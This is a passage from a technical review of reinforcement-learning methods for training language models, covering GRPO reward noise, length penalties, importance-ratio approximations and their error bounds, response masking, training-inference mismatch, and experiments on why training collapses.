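Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ReDit*, add a small random number, with an average of zero, to each response's reward before GRPO calculates the advantages. This makes the rewards vary without judging partial success. They report that this method needed only about 10% of the training steps to match ordinary GRPO's performance, and scored about 4% higher after similar training time. They also found fewer very small and very large gradients.

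Wei, Yu and colleagues explain the gain with the theorem that low reward variance slows learning. But that theorem concerns differences between responses, whereas random noise adds only variance to the gradient estimate, as in the test of RED.

The noise has its strongest effect when all the responses in a group would otherwise have the same reward. Without noise, their advantages would be zero and the gradient would vanish. Suppose four wrong responses receive noise of 0.03, −0.05, 0.01 and 0.01. The standard deviation is 0.03, so GRPO computes advantages of 1, −1.67, 0.33 and 0.33. The resulting update is as large as one from a group with real differences in quality, but its direction is random.

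Random updates can still change a model's behaviour, as Clay and colleagues found when they trained models on completely random rewards. On a narrow set of mathematics prompts, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved, apparently because training reinforced answers it already tended to give. OLMo 3's accuracy on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K fell from 86% to about 32%. Some of ReDit's gains may have a similar cause, since many of its experiments trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics. A comparison that added noise only to groups whose rewards already differed would help test this.

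### Soft penalties for long responses

Graded scores can also replace a sudden penalty. Training software usually cuts off responses that reach a maximum length and treats them as failures. *DAPO* points out that this adds noise to the reward, because the reasoning may be correct up to the cutoff. One remedy is overlong filtering, which leaves these responses out of the update. Another is a soft penalty that starts before the limit and grows with length.

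Suppose the length limit is 20,000 tokens and the penalty rises evenly from 0 to 1 over the last 4,000. A correct response of 18,000 tokens then earns 0.5 instead of 1. The penalty changes the objective, because a short correct answer can now earn more than a long correct one.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can give a small penalty a large effect on the advantages. If all four responses in a group are correct and one loses 0.1 for its length, the advantages are −1.73 for the long response and 0.58 for each of the others. A penalty of 0.01 would give the same advantages. If all four responses are wrong, length is again the only difference, so training favours shorter responses on problems that may need longer reasoning.

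*VL Norm* (2025) reports that neither remedy helped a 3-billion-parameter model on CountDown, an arithmetic puzzle. The soft penalty produced the shortest responses, and their brevity limited exploration and accuracy. Overlong filtering produced the longest, probably because the model was no longer penalised for exceeding the limit. A different length normalisation of the loss worked better than either.

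A strict length limit can also bring back the problem of identical rewards. *DLER* (2025) gives no reward to responses that exceed a target length. For many prompts, all 16 responses were too long and earned zero. When such prompts dominated training, the model learned to write responses much shorter than the target. With dynamic sampling, responses became shorter at first and then grew again to use the available length.

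Removing the length penalty can also cause problems. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a model that answers questions about sound earned credit when its reasoning met certain criteria. Its responses kept growing without a length penalty, but their length stayed stable when training included one. Under ordinary GRPO, which rewarded only the outcome, responses shrank almost to nothing.

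## Updating token by token on a reward for the whole response

PPO, GRPO and most of their successors weight each token by its own importance ratio instead of the ratio of the whole response. The update is therefore usually an approximation, even when the response-level reward is exactly what developers want. It uses a surrogate with one term per token in place of the expected reward J. The error is negligible when the current policy and the rollout policy nearly agree, but it can grow quickly with the length of the response.

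### From a product to a sum

Zheng, Lin and colleagues derive the surrogate from J. Write π for the current policy, μ for the rollout policy, and W for the importance ratio of the whole response, π(y | x)/μ(y | x). Averaging over responses from the rollout policy,

J = E[W R].

W is the product of the token ratios ρₜ. If the policies are close, each ratio is 1 plus a small deviation δₜ, so

W = Πₜ (1 + δₜ) ≈ 1 + Σₜ δₜ.

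The approximation drops every product of two or more deviations. For two tokens with deviations of 0.01, the exact ratio is 1.0201 and the approximation is 1.02.

For a response of T tokens, the sum of the token ratios is T + Σₜ δₜ. This differs from the approximation only by T − 1, which does not depend on the parameters and so has no gradient. The surrogate is therefore

J_token = E[R Σₜ ρₜ],

and its gradient is E[Σₜ ρₜ R ∇log π(yₜ | sₜ)]. This is REINFORCE with each token weighted by its own ratio. In practice, the advantage A replaces R.

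The table shows how well the sum approximates the product for a response of 1,000 tokens.

| Token ratios | Exact ratio W | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| All 1.001 | 2.72 | 2 |
| All 1.01 | about 21,000 | 11 |
| Half 1.01, half 0.99 | 0.95 | 1 |

In the last row, deviations of opposite sign almost cancel, so the approximation is good even though each token deviates as much as in the second row.

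The current policy's probabilities sum to 1, so at any position the ratio averages exactly 1 over tokens sampled from the rollout policy. Some cancellation is therefore normal, and the first two rows are extreme cases. If the ratios scatter independently around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.01, W mostly stays between about 0.7 and 1.3 for 1,000 tokens.

### Mismatch and staleness

Zheng, Lin and colleagues split each token's ratio into two factors:

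ρₜ = (π_old / μ) × (π / π_old).

Here π_old is the probability that the training software gives the token when it uses the parameters that generated the response. The first factor measures training–inference mismatch, and the second measures staleness. Suppose the inference software gave a token a probability of 0.50, the training software gives it 0.48 with the same parameters, and later updates raise that probability to 0.54. The factors are 0.96 and 1.125, and their product, the token's ratio, is 1.08.

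Mismatch arises because computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. The difference is usually tiny, but Yao, Liu and colleagues found tokens to which one program gave a probability of 1 and the other gave 0. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, are especially vulnerable because a rounding difference can change which parameters they use. Developers can reduce this effect by reusing the original choice of parameters during training, a technique called routing replay.

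Asynchronous systems add to staleness because they generate responses while training, so successive versions of the model may generate different parts of one response. The approximation holds only if both factors are close to 1.

### The error in the gradient

The surrogate's gradient is less accurate than its approximation of W. Differentiating W gives W Σₜ ∇log π(yₜ | sₜ), so the exact gradient weights every token by W, while the surrogate's gradient weights token t by ρₜ alone. For 1,000 tokens, each with a ratio of 1.001, the exact weight is 2.72 and the surrogate's weight is 1.001.

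For a response of two or more tokens, the two sets of weights agree only if every ratio is 1. If ρₜ = W for every token, all the ratios equal the same number r, and their product W is r^T. Since ratios are positive, r^T equals r only when r = 1.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*, bound the difference between the two gradients for one response by

|A| (e^D − 1) Σₜ ‖∇log π(yₜ | sₜ)‖, where D = Σₜ |log ρₜ|.

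With 1,000 ratios of 1.001, e^D − 1 is 1.72, almost exactly the difference between the two weights. The bound is much too loose when deviations cancel, because D sums their absolute values. With half the ratios at 1.01 and half at 0.99, e^D − 1 is about 22,000, but the weights differ by less than 0.06.

A large W also matters less if it is unrelated to the reward. For token t, the surrogate omits the product of all the other ratios. This product averages 1 over responses from the rollout policy, so the bias in the token's average gradient is the covariance between the product and the rest of the token's term, ρₜ A ∇log π(yₜ | sₜ). Rounding noise that is unrelated to success adds little bias. But updates raise the probability of successful responses, so the omitted product tends to be larger for them, and the surrogate gives them too little weight.

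Li, Li and colleagues use their bound to justify selective importance sampling, which resets many token ratios to 1. The method accepts each token with probability ρₜ/M, where M is the largest ratio of any candidate token at that position. In practice, the software checks only the most likely candidates to find M. Accepted tokens follow the current policy's distribution and need no correction, so their ratios are set to 1, while rejected tokens keep their original ratios.

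This can add bias, although the paper argues that it doesn't. Suppose the rollout policy gives two tokens, A and B, probabilities of 0.5 each, and the current policy gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, so M = 1.2. The method always accepts A and gives it a weight of 1. It accepts B two-thirds of the time, which gives B an average weight of 0.93. The weighted shares are then about 52% and 48% instead of 60% and 40%, so most of the correction is lost. Li, Li and colleagues report better results with the method on mathematics and search tasks, but the gain may come from lower variance rather than a more accurate gradient.

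### How the error grows with length

*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* bounds the error in the surrogate's value, the difference between the predicted and actual change in expected reward. If the predicted improvement exceeds the bound, the update is certain to increase expected reward.

The bounds use two measures of how far apart the policies are, KL divergence and total variation. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the policies' token probabilities. Here k and v are the largest KL divergence and the largest total variation at any token, and K and V are the same measures over whole responses.

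The classical bound considers each position in turn. By position t, the texts that the two policies have produced can differ in total variation by at most (t − 1)v. The change in the choice of the next token can alter the expected reward by at most 2v. Multiplying these, with another factor of 2 from the inequality that combines them, and adding up over all positions gives

2T(T − 1)v² ≤ T(T − 1)k.

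The error can therefore grow with the square of the response's length. For 4,096 tokens and k = 0.0001, the bound is 1,677, although the reward cannot exceed 1.

Part of the problem is that (t − 1)v can exceed 1, the maximum total variation. *Trust Region Masking* caps this bound at 1 and gives two better bounds on the difference between the texts. The first adds up the KL divergence over the earlier tokens and takes a square root, so it grows with √t instead of t. The second uses the divergence over whole responses, which does not depend on t. The table shows the results for 4,096 tokens with k = 0.0001, v = 0.005, K = 0.01 and V = 0.05.

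| Bound | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Classical, from KL divergence | T(T − 1)k | 1,677 |
| Classical, from total variation | 2T(T − 1)v² | 839 |
| Capped | 4v Σₜ min(1, (t − 1)v) | 79.9 |
| Square root, from KL divergence | (4/3)T^(3/2)k | 35.0 |
| Square root, from both measures | (8/3)T^(3/2)v√(k/2) | 24.7 |
| Whole response, from KL divergence | 2T√(kK) | 8.2 |
| Whole response, from total variation | 4TvV | 4.1 |

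Another bound, which uses the average divergence at each position, is at most 24.7 here and lower if the divergence is concentrated at a few positions.

Even a bound of 4.1 is uninformative, although the paper calls its guarantee non-vacuous. The bound guarantees an improvement only if the surrogate predicts a gain of more than 4.1, and the expected reward can rise by at most 1. If v and V shrink together, the last bound drops below 1 when v is below about 0.0025, half its value in the example. The bound from KL divergence, 2T√(kK), drops below 1 when k is below about 0.000012 and K is below 0.0012, roughly an eighth of their values in the example.

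The divergence would have to be much smaller still to guarantee a realistic improvement. If one update raises the expected reward by 0.01, the bound must be below 0.01, which requires v below about 0.00025 and V below 0.0025.

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact formula for the error. For two tokens, the error is the average of R δ₁δ₂, the product that the approximation dropped. The paper also proves a bound on the error that grows only linearly with response length. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is four times the total variation summed over the tokens of an average response. The surrogate's predicted improvement can never exceed that sum, so it is at most a quarter of the bound. The bound can therefore limit the damage from an update but can't guarantee an improvement.

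All these bounds describe the worst case, and training often works even when they are far above 1. Li and Liu (2025) consider the token-level bias tolerable when it comes only from parameter updates, because clipping can control those. They expect collapse to be more likely when large differences also come from the software or the choice of experts, which clipping does not remove.

### Trading bias against variance

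Developers can change the weights, leave out unreliable data, or do both. The next table compares the main options for a 1,000-token response with a positive advantage, in which every token has a ratio of 1.01.

| Method | Weight on each token | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token ratio | 1.01 | Can grow with length | Low |
| Response ratio | about 21,000 | None | Can grow exponentially with length |
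| Response ratio truncated at 2 | 2 | From the truncation | Limited |
| Length-normalised ratio (GSPO) | 1.01 before clipping | Depends on length | Low |
| Masking whole responses | 1.01 or 0 | From the token ratio and the omitted responses | Lower than without the mask |
| Divergence-based trust region | 1.01 or 0 for each token | From the token ratio and the omitted tokens | Lower than without the mask |

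### The full response ratio

Weighting every token by W removes the bias. Han and Hu (2026) write in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that response ratios give an unbiased estimate of the gradient of J, while token ratios give an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the surrogate.

The cost is variance. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, show that if the token ratios are independent and each has variance χ², the variance of W is

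(1 + χ²)^T − 1.

If the per-token probability ratios are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.01, their product over a 4,096-token response has a variance of about 0.5. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the variance is about 27,600, and a few responses with very large ratios determine nearly all of the update.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues weight token t by the product of the ratios up to position t, which reduces the variance, especially for early tokens. Leaving out the later ratios adds no bias if each token has its own advantage that does not depend on later tokens, because the later ratios average 1 whatever came before. The logarithm of the product still spreads out as the response gets longer, so they widen the clipping range in proportion to √t.

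Their experiments do not quite meet the condition for zero bias. Like GRPO, they give every token the advantage of the whole response, which depends on how the rollout policy continued after position t. The prefix ratio corrects the text before that point but not the continuation. Their method still had the best average accuracy, ahead of GRPO and GSPO, when they trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B to solve mathematics problems with Python.

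### Truncating the ratio

Truncated importance sampling replaces a ratio ρ with min(c, ρ), where c is a fixed limit. Developers can apply it to token ratios or to the ratio of the whole response. Li and Liu recommend truncating the response ratio, because this keeps the exact correction for most responses and limits the effect of the rest. Truncation introduces bias because it gives too little weight to responses or tokens that are much more likely under the current policy than under the rollout policy.

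Truncation also changes the effect of a baseline, as Han and Hu point out. Suppose the current policy gives tokens A and B probabilities of 0.5 each, but the rollout policy gave them 0.2 and 0.8. The ratios are 2.5 and 0.625. As in the earlier one-parameter examples, ∇log π is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. If every response earns a reward of 1, training should change nothing, and with the exact ratios the average gradient is indeed

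0.2 × 2.5 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.625 × 0.5 = 0.

With c = 2, it is −0.05, so training makes A less likely even though A and B earn the same reward. For the same reason, subtracting a baseline changes the average gradient. To correct this, Han and Hu centre the weighted gradients as well as the rewards. This adds nothing for response ratios if training already uses a group-mean baseline, but with truncated token ratios the group mean alone generally leaves a bias.

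The evidence on truncated token ratios is mixed. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* reports that they improve training when separate programs generate responses and compute gradients, and keep it stable even when the inference software uses very low precision. By contrast, in a test on 1,460 mathematics problems that the model could already sometimes solve, Qi and colleagues found that training with exact token ratios and no clipping eventually collapsed, and that training with truncated ratios collapsed sooner. Qi and colleagues suspect that truncation mostly affects unlikely tokens, whose ratios vary most, and so systematically weakens what the model learns from them.

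### GSPO's length-normalised ratio

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) gives all tokens in a response the same weight, the geometric mean of their ratios:

s = W^(1/T).

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* that the correction should apply to the whole response, because the reward does. They take the T-th root of W because otherwise a few tokens could change W drastically, and responses of different lengths would need different clipping ranges.

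"Group Sequence Policy Optimization" calls GRPO's objective "ill-posed" on the grounds that correcting each next-token distribution with a single sampled token adds noise instead of making the intended correction. This criticism is too strong. A single sample per position is noisy, but the estimate is unbiased for the surrogate, and the noise averages out over many responses. The Qwen team's later derivation also treats the token-level objective as a valid first-order approximation.

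GSPO's ratio is also only an approximate correction. *ReSPO* (2026) describes a bias in it that depends on response length. Suppose one response has 100 tokens and another has 1,000, and the logarithm of the token ratios averages 0.001 in each. GSPO gives both responses a weight of 1.001, but the exact ratios for the full responses are 1.11 and 2.72. *ReSPO* instead applies the same transformation to W at every length.

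Much of GSPO's effect may come from clipping, which removes the gradient from a response with a positive advantage when s exceeds 1.0004, and from one with a negative advantage when s drops below 0.9997. GRPO's range in the same experiments was 0.8 to 1.27 for each token. Within GSPO's range the weight is practically 1, so clipping mainly determines which responses contribute to the update. The upper limit corresponds to W = 1.49 for a response of 1,000 tokens and W = 55 for one of 10,000 tokens.

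In training a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, GSPO clipped a share of tokens about a hundred times that of GRPO, yet it learned more from the same amount of computation. It also trained stably without routing replay, which GRPO needed. Zheng, Liu and colleagues explain that a change of experts can sharply alter the probabilities of individual tokens, while the probability of the whole response remains fairly stable.

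The benefit seems smaller for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. *Token-Level Policy Optimization* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared GSPO with GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B. GSPO was ahead by less than a point on average across seven mathematics benchmarks.

### Masking whole responses

Another approach keeps the token ratios but leaves out responses for which they are unreliable. Trust Region Masking calculates the KL divergence between the two policies at every token and drops the whole response if the largest value exceeds a threshold. It still divides the gradient by the full batch size, so a dropped response counts as zero.

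The paper gives two reasons why ordinary clipping is not enough. First, clipping limits the ratio in only one direction for each sign of the advantage. Suppose the inference software gave a token a probability of 0.001 and the training software gives it 0.9, a ratio of 900. (The paper reverses these probabilities.) If the advantage is −0.25, clipping does not apply, and the token's weight is −225. Second, removing the token from the update would still leave the rest of the response in the update, and the model wrote that text after an unreliable choice.

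Masking does not restore the guarantee, as the paper acknowledges. The guarantee requires the divergence to be below the threshold in every text that the policy could produce, and if that condition holds, the mask has nothing to remove. The paper derives another guarantee without this condition, but it subtracts the share of dropped responses from the predicted improvement. Dropping 5% of responses subtracts 0.05, which is more than most single updates gain. In practice, the mask is useful because it removes the most damaging gradients and because developers can use its rejection rate to detect when the policies have drifted apart.

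In the paper's experiments with Qwen3-8B-Base, PPO clipping made the mismatch between the two policies worse, while the mask kept training stable with a threshold of 0.05. That threshold is 500 times the divergence in the numerical example. Even if the KL divergence over whole responses stayed at 0.01, the tighter KL bound would be about 183, so the theory motivates the method but does not explain why this threshold works.

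Using the largest divergence penalises long responses, which have more chances to exceed the threshold. If one token in 10,000 exceeds it, 90% of responses with 1,000 tokens pass, but only 37% of those with 10,000 tokens. A second version of the mask uses the average divergence. With thresholds of 0.1 for the largest divergence and 0.002 for the average, neither criterion was enough by itself, but training succeeded when both applied.

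Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, also mask by average divergence. They estimate it from the sampled token's probability alone, treating each choice as one between that token and all others. In earlier runs, they had kept only responses whose geometric-mean ratio was between 0.999 and 1.001, which rejected up to 99% of the data, and training collapsed. GSPO works with an even narrower range, perhaps because it clips in only one direction and usually compares two sets of probabilities from the training software, so its ratio excludes training–inference mismatch.

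### Ratios that cancel

A mask based on the geometric mean of the token ratios can also miss large changes that cancel out. Ratios of 10 and 0.1, for example, have a geometric mean of 1, although both probabilities changed tenfold. *When Speed Kills Stability* (Liu, Li et al., 2025) proposed a mask of this kind, and the training library verl includes it. DeepSeek-V3.2 uses a related rule for responses with negative advantages.

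*CARM* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes cancellation-aware response masking, which averages the absolute values of the log-ratios. Its score is exp(D/T), where D is the quantity in the bound on the gradient error. With a threshold of 1.02, at most 8.9% of the token ratios in an accepted response can fall outside 0.8 to 1.28.

One real response of 8,619 tokens had a geometric-mean score of 1.0025, below the geometric-mean mask's threshold of 1.005, and a CARM score of 1.0248, above CARM's threshold of 1.02. In a batch of 1,024 responses, the geometric-mean mask accepted 355 and CARM accepted 161. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics and four coding benchmarks after training. IcePop is an earlier method that masks individual tokens.

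| Mask | Qwen3.5-4B, mathematics | Qwen3.5-9B, mathematics | Qwen3.5-9B, coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.7% | 64.1% | 58.4% |
| IcePop | 36.9% | 57.9% | 65.4% |
| Trust Region Masking | 54.8% | 66.9% | 61.5% |
| Geometric mean | 61.6% | 67.3% | 65.3% |
| CARM | 63.5% | 70.4% | 68.3% |

CARM did best in all three settings, and every response-level mask beat training without one. Trust Region Masking rejected more mathematics responses than CARM but reached lower accuracy, so dropping more data was not better in itself.

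None of these masks makes the first-order approximation accurate for long responses. The geometric-mean mask accepted the response of 8,619 tokens with a score of 1.0025, which at that length means W is about two billion or one two-billionth. CARM's threshold would allow D = 171 at the same length, making the bound on the gradient error too large to be useful. Training can still succeed because the average bias depends on how the omitted ratios relate to success as well as on their size.

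### Trust regions based on divergence

A trust region limits how far the current policy may move from the rollout policy. PPO imposes one by clipping ratios, but Qi and colleagues argue that ratios are a poor measure of this movement for models with large vocabularies. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, its ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, although less than 1% of the total probability has moved. A fall from 0.99 to 0.80 moves 19% of the probability, but PPO doesn't clip it because the ratio, 0.81, is just inside the usual range.

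Total variation is half the average of |ρ − 1| over tokens from the rollout policy, so PPO's rule estimates the divergence from a single token. Qi and colleagues' method, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), estimates it from the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. If the change exceeds a threshold, DPPO blocks updates that would move the probability further from its value under the rollout policy, but still allows updates that would bring it back. An estimate from the 20 most likely tokens worked about as well as this simpler estimate.

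DPPO still weights each token by its own ratio, so it has the same first-order bias. It is meant to keep the policies close enough that this bias doesn't matter. In large runs with five configurations of Qwen3 models, DPPO learned faster than GRPO and remained stable, while the other methods often became unstable or collapsed.

To find out which updates caused instability, Qi and colleagues returned to the 1,460 mathematics problems and trained without clipping. They then blocked only updates to tokens with negative advantages whose probability had fallen by at least 0.5. These were at most 0.5% of the updates, but blocking them was enough to stabilise training. Raising the threshold to 0.8 blocked too few updates to stabilise it.

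The version of the old policy that defines the trust region also matters. verl's documentation describes a common arrangement with three policies, in which importance sampling corrects for the mismatch between the inference and training software, and clipping limits the distance from a reference policy in the training software. Qi and colleagues found that this can fail because clipping then ignores the mismatch. When they measured DPPO's divergence from probabilities recomputed by the training software, instead of those that generated the response, the mismatch grew and performance collapsed. They estimate that using the original probabilities also saves about 25% of the training compute by avoiding the recomputation.

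Researchers still disagree about whether masking individual tokens is enough. DPPO's results suggest that it can be. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, however, training with a token-level mask collapsed after about 1,200 updates, while training with their response-level mask remained stable for 6,000 updates on responses generated about four updates earlier. Without any mask, accuracy stopped improving after about 4,000 updates. Hu and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot use a short run to distinguish a reliable method from one that will fail later.

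## Experiments on why training collapses

The bounds on the token-level surrogate's error are too loose to predict when a run will fail, so researchers run controlled experiments instead. They remove one correction or add one known error, keep everything else the same, and see whether training collapses.

### The Qwen team's runs

Zheng and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, on 4,096 mathematics problems with a pass-or-fail reward. They tested it on 90 competition problems, with 32 attempts at each. As a stress test, they used 8-bit numbers for inference and 16-bit numbers for training, which makes the training–inference mismatch unusually large.

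The baseline method, MiniRL, stays close to the first-order surrogate. It weights each token by its full importance ratio, truncated at 5, and by the response's reward minus the group mean. It does not divide by the standard deviation or the response length. Clipping depends only on the staleness part of the ratio, with limits of 0.8 and 1.27.

The first experiments used each batch of 1,024 responses for a single update. There was no staleness, so clipping never applied and the ratio corrected only for mismatch. MiniRL trained stably and reached the highest accuracy. Without the mismatch correction, entropy dropped sharply and training soon collapsed.

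Another version divided each response's contribution by its length, as GRPO's original formula does. Training stayed stable, but accuracy was lower. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, which introduced Dr. GRPO, had already argued against this division because it gives long wrong answers a smaller penalty per token. Zheng and colleagues instead object that the division stops the surrogate from approximating J, even when the two policies are identical. In the gradient of J, every token receives the full advantage, however long the response.

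In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, dividing by length and omitting the correction both broke the first-order approximation to J, but only omitting the correction made training collapse. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that only surrogates that remain first-order approximations to J improve stability and performance. Dividing by length changes how much whole responses count relative to each other, whereas omitting the correction gives wrong weights to individual tokens within a response, which seems more dangerous.

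### Expert routing and replay

Each mixture-of-experts layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for every token. Only the few highest-scoring experts process the token. Suppose the last expert selected has a score of 0.1251 and the next has 0.1250. A rounding difference of 0.0002 can reverse their order, and the token then passes through different parameters. This changes the input to the next layer, which may change the experts selected there too.

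Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect on the logits, the scores the model converts into token probabilities. In a dense model, the two programs' logits differed only by about as much as rounding would explain. In a mixture-of-experts model, most differences were also small, but a few were very large. These large differences grew with the number of layers in which the programs selected different experts.

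Routing replay reuses earlier choices of experts during training and has two forms. Vanilla routing replay reuses the experts that the training software selected with the parameters that generated the response. This prevents later updates from changing the experts, but the training and inference software can still select different ones. Rollout routing replay removes both problems by reusing the experts that the inference software selected.

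Both forms of replay add bias because they train the model with fixed experts, but the model chooses its own experts when it is used. Vanilla replay avoids this bias in the first update on each batch, when the recorded experts are the ones the training software would choose anyway. Half of its updates are therefore free of this bias when there are two per batch, but only an eighth are when there are eight. Rollout replay is biased from the first update.

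With one update per batch, rollout replay reduced the mismatch but did not improve accuracy. It lowered accuracy further when combined with length normalisation, and training still collapsed when Zheng and colleagues omitted the mismatch correction. The original report on rollout replay did find a benefit, but Zheng and colleagues point out that its runs lasted at most 180 steps and used 16-bit inference.

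They then split larger batches into two, four or eight updates of 1,024 responses each. With two or four updates, training collapsed early if they left out either clipping or replay. Vanilla replay worked better with two updates per batch, and rollout replay worked better with four or eight, where vanilla replay could not keep training stable. This fits the bias described above, since avoiding bias in the first update matters most when there are few updates, and keeping the two policies close matters more when there are many.

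Once training was stable, runs with one update per batch and runs with several reached similar peak accuracy. In a separate test on a smaller model, three different sets of examples for the initial fine-tuning also led to similar final results.

### Removing the mismatch altogether

Corrections show the effect of mismatch only indirectly, because they add noise or bias. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) describes a more direct test. The researchers built VeXact, inference software whose token probabilities match those of the training software to the last bit. VeXact uses the same code as the training software for the model's calculations and fixes the order in which the GPU adds numbers, which otherwise depends on how many responses the GPU processes at once. Fixing the order slows generation.

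Without such measures, the two programs can even rank different tokens as most likely. In one sentence written by Qwen3-8B, the inference software chose the word "that" where the training software gave a higher probability to a colon and a line break. In training batches for a smaller model, the largest differences in log-probability were close to 1, so one program's probability was about 2.7 times the other's.

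The first experiment used REINFORCE with one update per batch, which excludes staleness and clipping. The researchers compared VeXact with vLLM, a widely used inference program. The table shows rewards for Qwen3-30B-A3B on the training problems and on the 2024 AIME competition.

| Inference software | Training reward | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, before the decline at step 280 | 0.574 | 0.293 |
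| vLLM, after the decline | 0.255 | 0.067 |
| VeXact | 0.753 | 0.534 |

Qwen3-1.7B, a dense model, was also unstable with vLLM and much more stable with VeXact. Mismatch alone can therefore cause collapse in dense models as well as mixture-of-experts models.

The second experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO and four updates per batch. GRPO divides each token's current probability by its old one. The training software can recompute the old probability or reuse the one from the inference software. With VeXact, the recomputed and reused probabilities are identical, and the training reward stayed around 0.93. With vLLM and recomputed probabilities, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 within 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to nearly zero after step 1,665. With vLLM and reused probabilities, the reward fell to about 0.4 but did not drop to zero.

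Recomputing the probabilities leaves the mismatch out of the ratio, so nothing corrects for it. Reusing them puts the mismatch into the ratio, but the update still follows the training software's gradient, which may not improve the model as it runs in the inference software. In a test of this over the first ten steps of training on GSM8K, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the opposite direction to the sign of their advantage with vLLM, compared with none with VeXact.

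The failure was also hard to detect. With recomputed probabilities, the estimated divergence between the current and old policies stayed nearly flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling.

Developers may not need an exact match, because truncating the mismatch ratio for each token and dropping responses with a large total mismatch brought training close to VeXact's results. Dropping responses based on mismatch alone worked better than dropping them based on the full ratio, which also includes the intended policy change.

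### Bias in token weights

The disagreement between the two programs often grows during training, even though they receive the same parameters after every update. In *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) trace this growth to bias in the weights that training gives to tokens.

Let Xₜ be a token's correct term in the objective and φₜ an additional weight. The weighted objective is

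E[Σₜ φₜXₜ] = E[Σₜ Xₜ] + E[Σₜ (φₜ − 1)Xₜ].

The last term is an unintended second objective. If the weights are wrong in the same way in every batch, training keeps increasing this term. Clipping sets φₜ to 0 for some tokens. Uncorrected mismatch in effect sets φₜ to the inference software's probability divided by the training software's, which favours tokens whose probability is higher in the inference software than in the training software. Dong and colleagues call the result objective-level hacking. It resembles reward hacking, but the fault is in the surrogate objective, and the reward may be correct.

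They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with four updates per batch and measured mismatch as the standard deviation of the ratio between the two programs' probabilities.

| Change | Effect on mismatch |
|---|---|
| GRPO with a truncated mismatch correction | Slower growth |
| GRPO with the upper clipping limit lowered from 1.28 to 1.24 and 1.20 | Faster growth with each reduction |
| GSPO, which clips whole responses | No abnormal growth |
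| GSPO with extra weight (1.2, 2 or 3) on tokens below 10% probability | Growth, faster with larger weights |
| GSPO with zero weight on those tokens | Growth |
| GSPO with random weights that average 1 | No abnormal growth |

The experiments that altered GSPO's weights give the clearest evidence, because they add a known error to a stable method. Consistently increasing the weight of unlikely tokens by 20% started the growth, while random errors with a standard deviation of 20% did not. The truncated correction also supports the explanation. It does not change how either program calculates probabilities, so it must have slowed the growth by changing the updates.

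The result on clipping is harder to interpret. After 400 updates, the strictest limit clipped 0.35% of tokens and the loosest clipped 0.13%. A stricter upper limit also restricts how much probability unlikely tokens can gain, which can reduce entropy, so bias may not be the only reason for the difference. Dong and colleagues did not test GRPO without clipping, so their result shows that stronger clipping can harm training, but not that removing clipping would make training more stable.

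They also trained a dense model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on different data. Its mismatch rose by only 2%, compared with 88% in the mixture-of-experts model over the same number of updates. Adding biased weights increased the mismatch in the dense model too.

Dong and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which mismatch distorts the weights, especially for unlikely tokens, and the distorted weights cause updates that increase the mismatch. This would explain why returning to an earlier checkpoint or changing the order of the training data often fails to prevent a collapse.

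### Training without the staleness correction

Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, found that small dense models can be trained without part of the importance ratio. In GRPO, the ratio multiplies each token's gradient and determines which tokens clipping removes. They tested these two functions separately by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, with two updates per batch.

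Setting the multiplier to 1 while keeping clipping had almost no effect over 300 steps. Keeping the multiplier but removing clipping made training unstable. The multiplier was also unnecessary for stability in DAPO and GSPO.

Dr. GRPO remained stable when either the multiplier or clipping was removed. Its final reward was 0.74 with both, 0.71 without the multiplier and 0.73 without clipping. Zhang, Kim and colleagues suggest that Dr. GRPO depends less on clipping than GRPO does because it makes smaller updates. If one response in a group of eight is correct, the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.33. GRPO divides by this number, which makes its advantages three times as large as Dr. GRPO's.

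With one update per batch, every ratio the software computes is 1, so clipping never applies. GRPO improved at first but collapsed within 800 steps. A weak penalty (β = 0.001) for moving away from the original model did not prevent the collapse, and the reward fell to zero around step 900.

The proposed remedy is Likelihood-Gated Policy Optimization (LGPO). It uses no importance ratios and drops responses that are very likely under the current policy, meaning those whose average token log-probability is above −0.15 (a typical token probability of about 0.86). LGPO stayed stable with one update per batch and with as many as 16. On mathematics, its average accuracy was 26.0% against GRPO's 25.5% for one model and 34.0% against 33.0% for another. Skipping the calculation of old probabilities reduced the time for one pass through the training data from 3.37 to 2.85 hours.

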